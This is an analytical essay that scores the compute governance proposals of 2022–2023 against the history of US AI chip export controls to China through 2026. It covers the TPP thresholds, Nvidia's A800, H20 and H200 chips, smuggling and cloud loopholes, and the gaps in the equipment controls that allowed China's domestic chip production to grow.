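# Compute governance proposals of 2022–2023, scored against the export-control record

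## What the proposals of 2022–2023 asked for

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power it runs on. "Compute" means both the processing power that trains and runs AI systems and the hardware that supplies it. The idea of governing AI this way dates back to at least 2020, when researchers at OpenAI remarked that chips, however fast, are made from physical materials that are "countable, trackable, and inspectable" (quoted in a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk). The US government cut off sales of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022, and ChatGPT came out the following month. By 2023 the idea had become a policy programme, with academics and think tanks proposing chip registries, inspections, licences for large data centres, and identity checks on anyone who rents a great deal of computing power.

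### Why compute looked governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. It appeared in February 2024, after every proposal described below, and mostly collects what its nineteen authors and the people around them had worked out over the previous two years. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) had already cited it as concurrent work in March 2023, and two of the nineteen, Lennart Heim and Janet Egan, also wrote one of the proposals. The paper is therefore a good guide to the premises the proposals shared, but not an independent check on them.

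One premise is that AI capability depends heavily on compute. The amount of compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so the growth came largely from developers buying more chips. They kept buying because more compute had reliably produced more capable systems. If that continues, a government can monitor and restrict who builds the most capable AI by monitoring and restricting large quantities of compute.

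The other premise is that governments can in fact do this, and here Sastry and colleagues point to four properties.

Compute is detectable because a leading training run needs thousands of AI chips (processors for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100) working together, usually in one data centre. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, at 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip unit, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding storage and cooling. A site like that needs permits, a power connection and a very large building. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. It acknowledges that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding one does not reveal what is running in it.

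Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by disconnecting the power if necessary, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once. Data and algorithms, by contrast, can be copied for almost nothing once published, and the US government found in the 1970s that it could not restrict even a single encryption algorithm, RSA. A trained model is similarly hard to control because it is a file of numbers, its weights, and a thief who obtains the file can run it on far fewer chips than the developer needed to train it. This is the main reason to act at the training stage, since regulators who wait until a model is in use may never find all the copies.

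The third property is that compute is quantifiable. Regulators count it in two units. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, or floating-point operations, where one FLOP is a single arithmetical step such as a multiplication. The power of a chip is a matter of speed, and for this the US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operation (how many binary digits each number takes up). An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

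TPP = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

Multiplying by bit length makes scores comparable between chips, because most AI chips work faster on shorter numbers. A chip that doubles its rate when the numbers are half as long gets the same TPP either way. A chip's rate multiplied by its running time gives the total number of operations. Ten thousand H100s running continuously at their 16-bit peak would need about 117 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which a US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report a model. Real training runs reach only part of the peak rate, so they need more chips or more days.

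Few companies can make the hardware. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest circuit patterns. Nvidia designed over 90 percent of the graphics processors in data centres. This concentration gives the United States unusual reach. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, can require firms to get an export licence before they ship, re-export or transfer a controlled item abroad.

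Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and rate no other input (data, algorithms or human talent) high on any. The ratings are their own judgements, and they list several ways the ratings could go out of date. Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability. Some dangerous systems may never need much compute. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which outdid humans at predicting protein structures with about a hundredth of the compute of a model like GPT-4.

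The more troublesome objection is that export controls give their targets a reason to undermine the properties the controls rely on. Smugglers make chips harder to detect. A firm that cannot buy chips can rent them from someone who holds them lawfully, and then excluding the firm depends on the owner's willingness to do so. A country cut off from a concentrated supply chain can spend heavily on building another. Sastry and colleagues listed evasion and "decoupling" among the risks, but the four properties don't show how large those effects will be.

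### The proposals

Most of these proposals appeared after BIS issued its October 2022 controls. One exception is an August 2022 submission to a British government review, in which staff of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and the AI developer Anthropic proposed that governments monitor compute. The 2023 proposals took the controls as given and aimed to extend them, repair them or add something more selective alongside them. Because they came later, they cannot be credited with the original limits on chip sales.

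The proposals also had different goals. Some addressed the risk of dangerous AI from any developer, including American ones, and called for rules on training runs everywhere. Others aimed to make the controls on China work. The export-control record is a direct test of the second group. For the first group, it provides more evidence about the tools, such as whether anyone can track chips, than about the goal.

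Shavit, at Harvard, belongs mainly to the first group. He designed a scheme in which chips occasionally record their own activity and inspectors check a sample of the chips. He hoped this verification might let the United States and China agree on permitted uses, and so avoid or even reverse some export restrictions.

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments, and followed it with a policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). The brief asks governments to make access to large amounts of compute conditional on a comprehensive risk assessment. It also asks for chip firmware that can alert regulators to unauthorised training runs, and for wider know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require suppliers to identify their customers. The institute objected that the 2022 controls required licences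 only for certain destinations. A developer could therefore assemble any number of chips inside the United States without BIS learning of it, and Chinese companies were already renting access to chips they were barred from buying.

Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, offered a menu with very little detail. Luke Muehlhauser worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board, though he gave the views as his own. He warned that nobody had worked out any of the ideas far enough for immediate use and that some could turn out to do harm. Four of the twelve depend directly on compute:

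- The government should track chips above a capability threshold, perhaps the one in the October 2022 controls, and require a licence from anyone who brings large numbers of them together.
- Advanced chips should carry security features. These could help verify compliance with export controls, limit the connections between chips, or allow a remote shutdown in an emergency.
- Large clusters should have a means of rapid shutdown, for which a plain power switch off the network might do. Muehlhauser believed that most data centres had none.
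- Export controls should cover the most capable models as well as chips. The trigger could be training compute, for example as much as $1 billion could buy in 2023.

A fifth idea, a licence to develop frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), only partly involves compute. The other seven concern security, safety testing, two kinds of research funding, antitrust law, incident reports and liability.

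Muehlhauser deliberately left hardware export controls off the list. He explained in a footnote that he saw both pros and cons in them, but thought some of his other ideas might need them. Controls on chipmaking equipment help preserve a single supply chain, to which later safety rules could be applied. He also saw the October 2022 controls as a model for diplomacy, in which the United States acts first and then persuades other influential countries to join. On this view, the controls are worth having partly for what they make possible later, which is a different standard from whether they slow China down.

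The papers that dealt directly with China were surprisingly cautious about new restrictions. BIS treated cloud computing as a service, which the export rules did not cover, so a Chinese firm could lawfully use chips abroad that it could not import. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined this loophole in *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, a two-part analysis whose first part appeared in May 2023. CSET advised against a control on all Chinese cloud customers, which it considered unworkable and possibly harmful. In the second part, it considered a narrower rule against military, security and intelligence users more feasible, but acknowledged that suppliers would struggle to identify them.

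Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed requiring KYC checks on the largest cloud customers and likewise rejected a blanket ban. Records from these checks could help BIS enforce export controls and help the government detect a sudden advance by a domestic developer.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* in 2023. In it, Fist and Grunewald forecast large-scale smuggling and recommended a registry of exported chips with random inspections. They also wanted BIS to receive about $57 million more a year, most of it to modernise enforcement in general.

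The table sets out each request beside a claim that later events could bear out or contradict.

| Author | Date | Request | Checkable claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | March 2023 | Activity records on AI chips, inspections of a sample, and supply-chain monitoring that accounts for every chip | Inspectors could detect a large training run that broke the rules, with high probability, even against state hackers |
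| Future of Life Institute | 12 April 2023 | A risk assessment before access to large amounts of compute; KYC rules for cloud providers and high-volume hardware suppliers | Training the most powerful systems will probably remain too expensive for all but the best-resourced developers |
| Muehlhauser | 17 April 2023 | Chip tracking, licences for large clusters, security features on chips, shutdown mechanisms, export controls on models | Without chip tracking, undeclared compute can defeat the other rules |
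| CSET | May–June 2023 | No general control on Chinese cloud customers; possibly a narrower one for military, security and intelligence users | Cloud controls will probably fail without KYC rules; Chinese use of foreign clouds may become common if the gap in chips widens |
| Egan and Heim | October 2023 | KYC checks, record-keeping and reports on high-risk customers, above a compute threshold | Control of rented compute is more precise than control of chip sales, because a provider can cut off access at any time |
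| CNAS (Fist and Grunewald) | 24 October 2023 | A chip registry with random inspections; a licence or reporting duty for high-volume exports; more funds for BIS | Smugglers could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year; holding them to tens or hundreds would significantly hinder China's leading models |

Some of these claims are easier to test than others. CNAS and CSET predicted how Chinese buyers would behave under rules that already existed, so their predictions can be checked against what happened, regardless of later US policy. Shavit's claim is about a system that someone would first have to build, and he acknowledged that it depended on unsolved technical problems.

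Three questions therefore apply to each proposal: whether a government adopted it, whether the prediction that went with it held, and whether the measure, once in force, had the effect the proposal claimed. Each question needs its own answer. The CNAS forecast assumed that BIS would go on enforcing the rules with roughly its existing budget, so it could prove accurate even if the registry was never created, and an accurate forecast of smuggling would still not show that a registry stops it. Adoption is weak evidence of influence, because officials may reach the same measure for their own reasons, and it is no evidence of success. Effect is the hardest to judge because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the measure. If a government heeds a warning in time, the predicted harm may never occur, and the warning will look mistaken.

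## Limits on the chips that may be sold to China

Before October 2022, the main American proposals did not call for a general ban on selling AI chips to China. Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of CSET argued in 2020 that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan should withhold the equipment for making advanced chips. China would then have to keep buying the chips from abroad, and sellers could refuse particular customers, such as the military. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, also recommended tighter equipment controls in its final report of March 2021, along with a national goal of staying at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

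A country that aims for a two-generation lead can still sell its older products. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned that aim in a September 2022 speech, arguing that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. Three weeks later BIS restricted the equipment and the chips together. This went further than either proposal and gave up the Chinese dependence on American chips that Khan and Flynn had wanted to preserve. The 2023 papers from CSET and CNAS, on cloud access and smuggling, said little about where BIS had set the limit, although this turned out to matter a great deal.

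### The October 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added an entry for AI chips, numbered 3A090, to the list of controlled goods. A chip bound for China came under it only if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting traffic in both directions and leaving out connections to ordinary working memory.
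- Its processing power was 4,800 or more, on essentially the measure that BIS later named TPP.

An exporter needed a licence for any such chip, and BIS would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. BIS said the controls were meant to limit China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons design, and its surveillance of its own citizens.

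The condition on transfer speed exists because developers train a large model by splitting it across thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. If the links are slow, the chips sit idle until data arrives, however fast each one calculates.

Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for AI training at the time, performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, according to Nvidia's specifications, and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second:

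312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 was 4 percent over the limit for processing performance and exactly at the limit for transfer speed. The newer H100, with a processing performance score of 15,832 and a transfer speed of 900 gigabytes per second, was far over both limits.

A chip was controlled only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one of them. It released the A800, an A100 with the same processing power but a transfer speed reduced to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it did the same to the H100 to make the H800. Nvidia could lawfully sell both new chips to China without a licence. The H800 had more than three times the processing power of the A100, which remained controlled.

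The slower links made large training runs somewhat less efficient, but engineers can partly work around them by arranging the computation so that chips exchange less data. For about a year, the rule limited only the speed of the links between chips, and Chinese buyers could still get the full processing power of Nvidia's best product.

### The revision of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) announced a replacement test on 17 October 2023, effective a month later. It dropped transfer speed altogether. Processing power alone could now bring a chip under control, and for less powerful chips BIS added a second measure, performance density:

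performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and the area counts only logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors. The law firm Baker McKenzie explained the change as a response to a workaround in which a buyer replaces one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same combined power. Limiting density prevents this. If a designer split an A100, whose die measures 826 square millimetres, into two equal halves, each would have a TPP of only 2,496, well below 4,800. But the area would also halve, so the density would stay at about 6.0, which is high enough for each half to be controlled.

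| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip that fit any row was controlled. Exporters could ship data-centre chips in the lower tier under an exception that required them to notify BIS first. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as most gaming cards, were controlled only if their TPP reached 4,800. BIS also extended the licence requirement to many other countries and to companies with a Chinese parent company.

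The A800 still had a TPP of 4,992 and the H800 still had 15,832, so both fell into the first row. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20. It performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and uses a die the size of the H100's, 814 square millimetres:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 falls below the third row's TPP threshold by 32 points and the fourth row's density threshold by about 0.3. Its large die helped, because unused silicon still counts towards the area and so lowers the density.

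The H20 had only 15 percent of the H100's processing power, so the revised test sharply reduced what China could buy. But BIS no longer considered transfer speed, and Nvidia restored that speed to the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second. The test also left out memory, and the H20 had more memory than the H100, with faster access. This advantage matters mostly for inference, which means running a finished model, because the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory to produce each word, and the reading often takes longer than the arithmetic.

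This explains a disagreement about how good the H20 was. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2025), a Washington think tank that opposed restricting the chip, described its specifications as comparable to the H100's. That is fair for memory, but the H100 has more than six times the H20's processing power, which is what BIS had chosen to regulate.

### The reversals of 2025

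Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence for more than a year. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that the chip now needed one, as did any chip that matched its memory speed or transfer speed. Officials had in effect added the features missing from the 2023 test, but they did so by letter and published no new threshold. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion charge, which ITIF cited as evidence that the government had gone too far.

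The ban lasted about three months, during which smugglers still supplied better chips. In July Nvidia announced that the administration would grant licences. In August the administration proposed that Nvidia and AMD hand over 15 percent of their revenue from China in return, but they had not finalised the arrangement by November, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip as Huang warns China could seize*.

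The next request was for the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's Hopper generation. Officials had hinted that they might accept a Blackwell chip 30 to 50 percent weaker than the original, but in November 2025 a White House official confirmed that they would not. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, had estimated that the B30A would be more than twice as powerful as the best chip from Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier.

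On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 instead, in exchange for 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 is a Hopper chip with the processing power of the H100 and more memory. It is older and weaker than the B30A, but it has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, and BIS would ordinarily have refused to license it under the 2023 test. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that officials had come to believe outright denial was speeding up China's own chip programme. About six weeks earlier, Trump had agreed a trade truce with President Xi Jinping without offering any chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw little logic in withholding the chips from that deal and then releasing them without getting anything from China in return.

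### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into regulation with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective 15 January. The licence requirement stayed, but BIS would review applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips that had both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

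By the manufacturers' specifications, the H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, and AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit of 21,000. BIS named both chips as examples. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, calculated that the new rule allowed chips 13 times more powerful than before. His figure matches the new limit divided by 1,600, the lowest TPP in the 2023 test. The H200 is 6.7 times as powerful as the H20, the chip China had been buying.

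The applicant has to certify several things:

- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The sales will not delay any American order or take foundry capacity (the capacity of factories that make chips to other firms' designs) away from chips of similar or higher quality for American users.
- The chips will not go to military users, and the buyer will screen anyone who uses them remotely.
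- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment in the United States before export.

Applicants must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other countries. The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS continued to presume denial for Chinese-owned data centres elsewhere.

The 25 percent charge comes from a separate proclamation of 14 January. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but TSMC makes these chips abroad, and they have to enter the United States for testing. The government can therefore collect the charge as an import tariff before the chips leave for China. In CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders noted that, of the chips that qualified under the rule, the tariff applied only to the H200 and the MI325X. They took this as a sign that the administration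 meant to approve only those two.

### How much compute the cap would allow

The cap depends on past American sales, which Nvidia does not publish by model. Egan and Sanders started from an estimate that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, assumed that 85 percent went to American users, and halved the result to get 850,000. Adding AMD's chips brought the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. They expected the cap to grow little, because American buyers had moved on to Blackwell. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), used the same figure but projected that the cap would rise by about 150,000 a quarter at first.

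McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, assumed that all two million had gone to American users and so put the cap at about a million H200s. He estimated that a million H200s would raise the AI compute China installed in 2026 by 250 percent, to three and a half times what it would install using only its own chips. Adding a million H100s, which the rule would also permit, would double the increase.

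His percentage implies that China's own production in 2026 would equal about 400,000 H200s. Egan and Sanders estimated 390,000 by averaging two quite different forecasts, and acknowledged that output could be much higher if China overcame its shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need. IAPS cited a range from the Institute for Progress of 227,400 to 606,400 Hopper-equivalents a year, over which a million H200s would add between about 165 and 440 percent. The sales would clearly increase China's supply, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as exact as 250 percent. That figure also covers only one year's new installations. The increase in China's total stock would be smaller because the country already had chips from earlier years, and the comparison leaves out smuggled and rented chips.

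All of these estimates are maximums. They would be good forecasts only if BIS approved the licences, Nvidia had the chips to sell and Beijing let Chinese firms buy them.

### What Nvidia actually sold

On 14 July 2026, six months after the rule took effect, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing that there had been "very few shipments" relative to the licences BIS had authorised. *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute critical of the sales, reported his remark. Kessler added that BIS had turned down some orders and that buyers had to accept inspections, but he did not say whether any inspection had taken place.

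Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She announced on the same call that Nvidia had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

The two statements are compatible. Nvidia's quarter began in late July, about two weeks after Kessler's testimony, so he and Kress were describing different periods. Kessler was also comparing shipments with the amount licensed, and a modest share of a large amount could still be worth a lot of money.

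IAPS estimated that the 25 percent charge would raise at most $6.75 billion on 900,000 chips, which implies a price of $30,000 each. At that price, the $2.4 billion Nvidia sold in the quarter equals roughly 80,000 H200s, about 9 percent of what CNAS thought the cap allowed and a fifth of its estimate for China's entire domestic production in 2026. The number is uncertain because Kress's category may include complete systems, or H20s, which sell for less.

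A report in The Indian Express, citing Reuters, is harder to reconcile with these. It said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending approval from Chinese regulators to enter the mainland. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. At least one of the figures is wrong, unless Nvidia recorded most of those sales at another time or the chips reached Hong Kong by some other route. Either way, chips stored in Hong Kong do not add to the compute that Chinese developers can use.

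Kress did not say why Nvidia had stopped or whether it might start again. The announcement came a day after BIS issued new restrictions on remote access to chips abroad, and a week after Nvidia replaced Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied hardest for the sales. The January policy on H200s was still in place, so in November 2026 the company was selling China less than the government allowed.

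### Whether the gap in chips widened

Proposals in 2023 were often based on the expectation that if BIS kept its limit fixed while American chips improved, the gap between the chips Chinese buyers could import and those everyone else could buy would grow each year. CSET's forecast about foreign clouds, for example, depended on whether that gap widened.

The table compares the best Nvidia chip that China could legally obtain with a leading Nvidia chip sold elsewhere, using TPP calculated from Nvidia's specifications.

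| Period | Best for China (TPP) | Leading chip elsewhere (TPP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 2023 | H800 (15,832) | H100 (15,832) | 1.0 |
| 2024 | H20 (2,368) | H100 and H200 (15,832) | 6.7 |
| Early 2025 | H20 (2,368) | B200 (36,000) | 15.2 |
| April to July 2025 | None in practice | B200 (36,000) | – |
| Late 2025 | H20 under licence (2,368) | B200 (36,000) | 15.2 |
| From January 2026 | H200 under licence (15,832) | B200 (36,000) | 2.3 |

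The expectation proved correct while the 2023 limit stood. The gap more than doubled when the B200, the first widely sold Blackwell chip, reached the market. But the first limit produced no gap in processing power, because of the H800, and the January 2026 rule removed most of the gap that the 2023 limit had created. The last two ratios somewhat understate the gap, because Nvidia had a stronger Blackwell chip on sale by then and released its next generation, Rubin, during 2026.

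The proposals did not allow for how often the government would change its policy. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, spoke of a policy that would achieve much of its aim in "five or six years". The think tank's early assessment of the controls treated the idea that they could significantly slow China as only a hypothesis. The chip limits lasted three years and two months before Trump approved the H200, so the hypothesis was not tested for as long as Raimondo had in mind, and it is hard to count the results for or against a fixed limit.

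A developer with weaker chips can compensate by buying more of them, though this takes more electricity and engineering. The Carnegie Endowment therefore argued that the number of chips China could accumulate mattered much more than which model it could buy, and that H200 sales need not end the American advantage if they remained small. CNAS calculated that if total American compute kept tripling every year while the number of chips exported to China stayed fixed, the American lead in compute would widen even with the H200 sales. The number of exports could easily rise, however, because the same administration or a later one could apply the 50 percent formula to newer chips. McGuire estimated that doing so for Nvidia's GB300 in 2027 would permit sales of 2.5 million chips and raise the compute China installed that year by more than 1,000 percent.

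### The case for managed sales, and the replies

The administration's argument for selling the H200 resembles Khan and Flynn's 2020 proposal. Kessler predicted in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also use CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming them, and Nvidia's sales take orders away from Huawei. Huang warned that China could win the AI race, pointing out that its government subsidises electricity for data centres, so its firms could afford to run less efficient domestic chips.

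Beijing's behaviour is the main difficulty for this argument. Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of the H20 in August 2025 and then held up large H200 imports, even though the United States had approved more than ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. A government that controls the volume of imports can admit enough foreign chips to fill a shortage and reserve the rest of the market for its own suppliers. FDD expected China to do this, and called the purchases a reversible measure that gave China time. Advocates of sales could answer that Washington's sudden H20 ban had made Beijing distrust the supply, and that steadier access from the start might have kept Chinese buyers loyal. No one can test this, but by 2026 the United States could not offer a steady supply.

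A second argument for the sales is that the H200 is no longer the best chip. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) partly defended the sales on this ground, adding that China did not need the H200 to compete because it already held about a quarter of global capacity. The survey of AI supercomputers that CNAS used implies a share nearer 14 percent. More importantly, a large number of H200s can be powerful together even if each is no longer the best chip. Egan and Sanders estimated that the chips allowed under the full cap would have about twice the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, enough to train models as good as the leading American ones. Sullivan, by then out of office, called the decision "nuts".

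Nvidia and AMD use revenue from China to pay for research, and CSIS warned in its early assessment that losing the Chinese market could weaken American firms over time. This is a weak argument for sales when Nvidia can sell its chips elsewhere, as it could in January 2026. TSMC's chief executive said that its most advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand, and SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, had sold its output for the whole year. H200s use the same TSMC process and packaging as Blackwell, so new production for China would probably displace better chips for other customers. Analysts cited in CSIS's *Export Controls* raised the same concern. IAPS estimated that the charge would bring the Treasury at most 0.13 percent of a year's federal tax revenue.

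The safeguards are harder to defend than the principle. McGuire thought that an honest reading of the supply conditions would block most or all exports, while a loose one would allow the sales that the rule describes as dangerous. The condition on military use has a similar problem, because the Pentagon lists Tencent and Alibaba as Chinese military companies and both received approval. IAPS pointed out that BIS has very little leverage once the chips arrive. It cannot switch off an H200 remotely, and a threat to refuse future orders means little to a firm that has already bought all it needs. Kessler's inspections would address some of these problems if BIS carried them out and published the results, but they would not reveal who was using the chips over a network.

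AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggested a compromise based on the older idea of a fixed lead. The government would cap the quantity of exported chips and peg their quality to the best that China can make. The quality limit would rise only as China's own industry improved, so exports would compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers much that they could not get at home. The H200 was well above that limit in January 2026. To set the peg, though, BIS would need a reliable estimate of how good China's chips are and how many it can make, and the forecasts for 2026 alone differed by more than a factor of two.

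## Equipment controls and China's own chips

In 2023, people already disagreed about how good China's own chips would become. That October, CNAS predicted that they would probably trail American and allied chips "for years to come". Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, expected a significant lag over the next decade. Erich Grunewald co-wrote both papers, so they count as one opinion. CNAS did not defend its forecast at length, but it opened its paper by noting that China could not legally import the tools for making advanced chips, and the forecast makes little sense without that restriction.

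Companies that sold to China predicted that the restrictions would backfire. Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, told Bloomberg in January 2023 that if China could not buy chipmaking machines, it would eventually develop its own. In May, Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the Financial Times much the same about AI chips. Both companies stood to lose sales, which is a reason to treat the predictions with caution but not to dismiss them.

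The two predictions are compatible, because Chinese firms could make far more of their own chips and still make worse ones. The critics also claimed that China would become self-sufficient sooner with the controls than without them, which is much harder to test than a lag in performance.

### How a foundry makes an AI chip

A foundry builds chips on wafers, discs of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines deposit thin films, etch parts of them away and inspect the result. After many rounds of these steps, the wafer is ready to be cut into dies. The industry labels each generation of the process with a size in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means denser circuits.

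By 2018 TSMC was making 7 nm chips with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) ones. But DUV needs several exposures where EUV needs one, which takes longer and leaves more room for error.

Some dies on every wafer turn out defective. The usable share is called the yield, and it falls as dies get larger, because a large die is more likely to contain a flaw. In the simplest model,

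yield = e<sup>−D × A</sup>

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in 2025, gives figures for TSMC's 7 nm process that fit this well. About 41.5 percent of Nvidia's dies had no defects, against more than 90 percent of Apple's much smaller phone chips. For a die the size of Nvidia's A100, the first figure implies about 0.11 defects per square centimetre. A phone chip with a tenth of the area would then have a yield of about 92 percent.

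SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, did considerably worse. CSIS's industry sources put its yield on the die for Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip, at about 20 percent in early 2025. The die measures 666 square millimetres, so the model implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre, more than twice TSMC's rate. Roughly 80 of these dies fit on a wafer:

80 × 0.20 = 16 working dies

Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, joins two such dies in one package, and about a quarter of the packages fail. One wafer therefore gives about six finished chips. The Financial Times reported a yield of 40 percent, which would mean about twice as many chips, but CSIS's sources said the newspaper was wrong. The bank Mizuho estimated a yield of about 30 percent, according to Wccftech.

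The chip also gets its HBM during packaging. According to the research institute Epoch AI, a single die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers place several side by side on a shared base that connects them, with the HBM stacks next to them. Without HBM, a finished die is of little use for training large models. The United States could therefore restrict China's output by withholding lithography machines, other tools, foreign foundry services or memory. It eventually tried all four, but years apart.

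### Gaps in the equipment controls

The Dutch government informally agreed in early 2020 to block EUV exports, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. Other tools were much easier to buy. When the United States put SMIC on its trade blacklist in December 2020, it planned to refuse only items "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nm and below. Very few tools fit that description, because foundries can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of their equipment from one generation to the next. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* reported in 2023 that exporters pointed this out in their applications and often got licences. Over six months, the Commerce Department approved nearly $42 billion of sales to SMIC.

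The October 2022 rules were much stricter. BIS banned a narrow set of deposition tools from China altogether, but for most other equipment the ban depended on use. A supplier could not sell anything it knew would help make logic chips of 16 nm or below, or advanced memory, and it could not sell to a chip factory without finding out what the factory made. BIS also restricted Americans from helping with such work. By cutting off spare parts and maintenance as well as new machines, officials hoped to force SMIC back to older chips.

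Foreign suppliers took over much of the business of selling chipmaking machines to China for most of a year. Japan's controls began in late July 2023 and the Netherlands' in September, and Dutch firms had until 1 January 2024 to complete deliveries they already had licences for. Chinese imports of chipmaking machines rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, according to customs data analysed by the Financial Times. Most of the imports came from those two countries. By December 2024, SMIC had enough DUV machines to make 85,000 advanced wafers a month, more than four times its 7 nm output at the time.

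The shortage shifted to American tools for deposition, etching and inspection. CSIS also doubted that the allied controls would hold without rules equivalent to the American ones on foreign subsidiaries and foreign-made goods. South Korean firms were selling China spare parts and training its engineers.

SMIC got many of the missing American tools from other companies in China. Two chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought theirs legally after telling suppliers they would make only older chips and had no connection with Huawei. They never used some of the machines. CSIS's sources said SMIC took over this equipment, along with tools from a Huawei factory, in a transfer completed in early 2025. SMIC then expected to raise its 7 nm production from 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month by the end of the year.

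The most damaging weakness in the 2022 design was probably that it restricted machines based on their intended use. Such a restriction is hard to enforce when the buyer can move a machine to another factory in the same country.

In December 2024, BIS added 24 types of equipment to the controls, blacklisted 140 more organisations, most of them Chinese, and banned sales of HBM to China. Bloomberg had reported the planned HBM ban in August, which gave Huawei about four months to buy. Huawei stockpiled at least a year's supply, mostly from Samsung, according to CSIS's sources.

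### The 2023 phone chip

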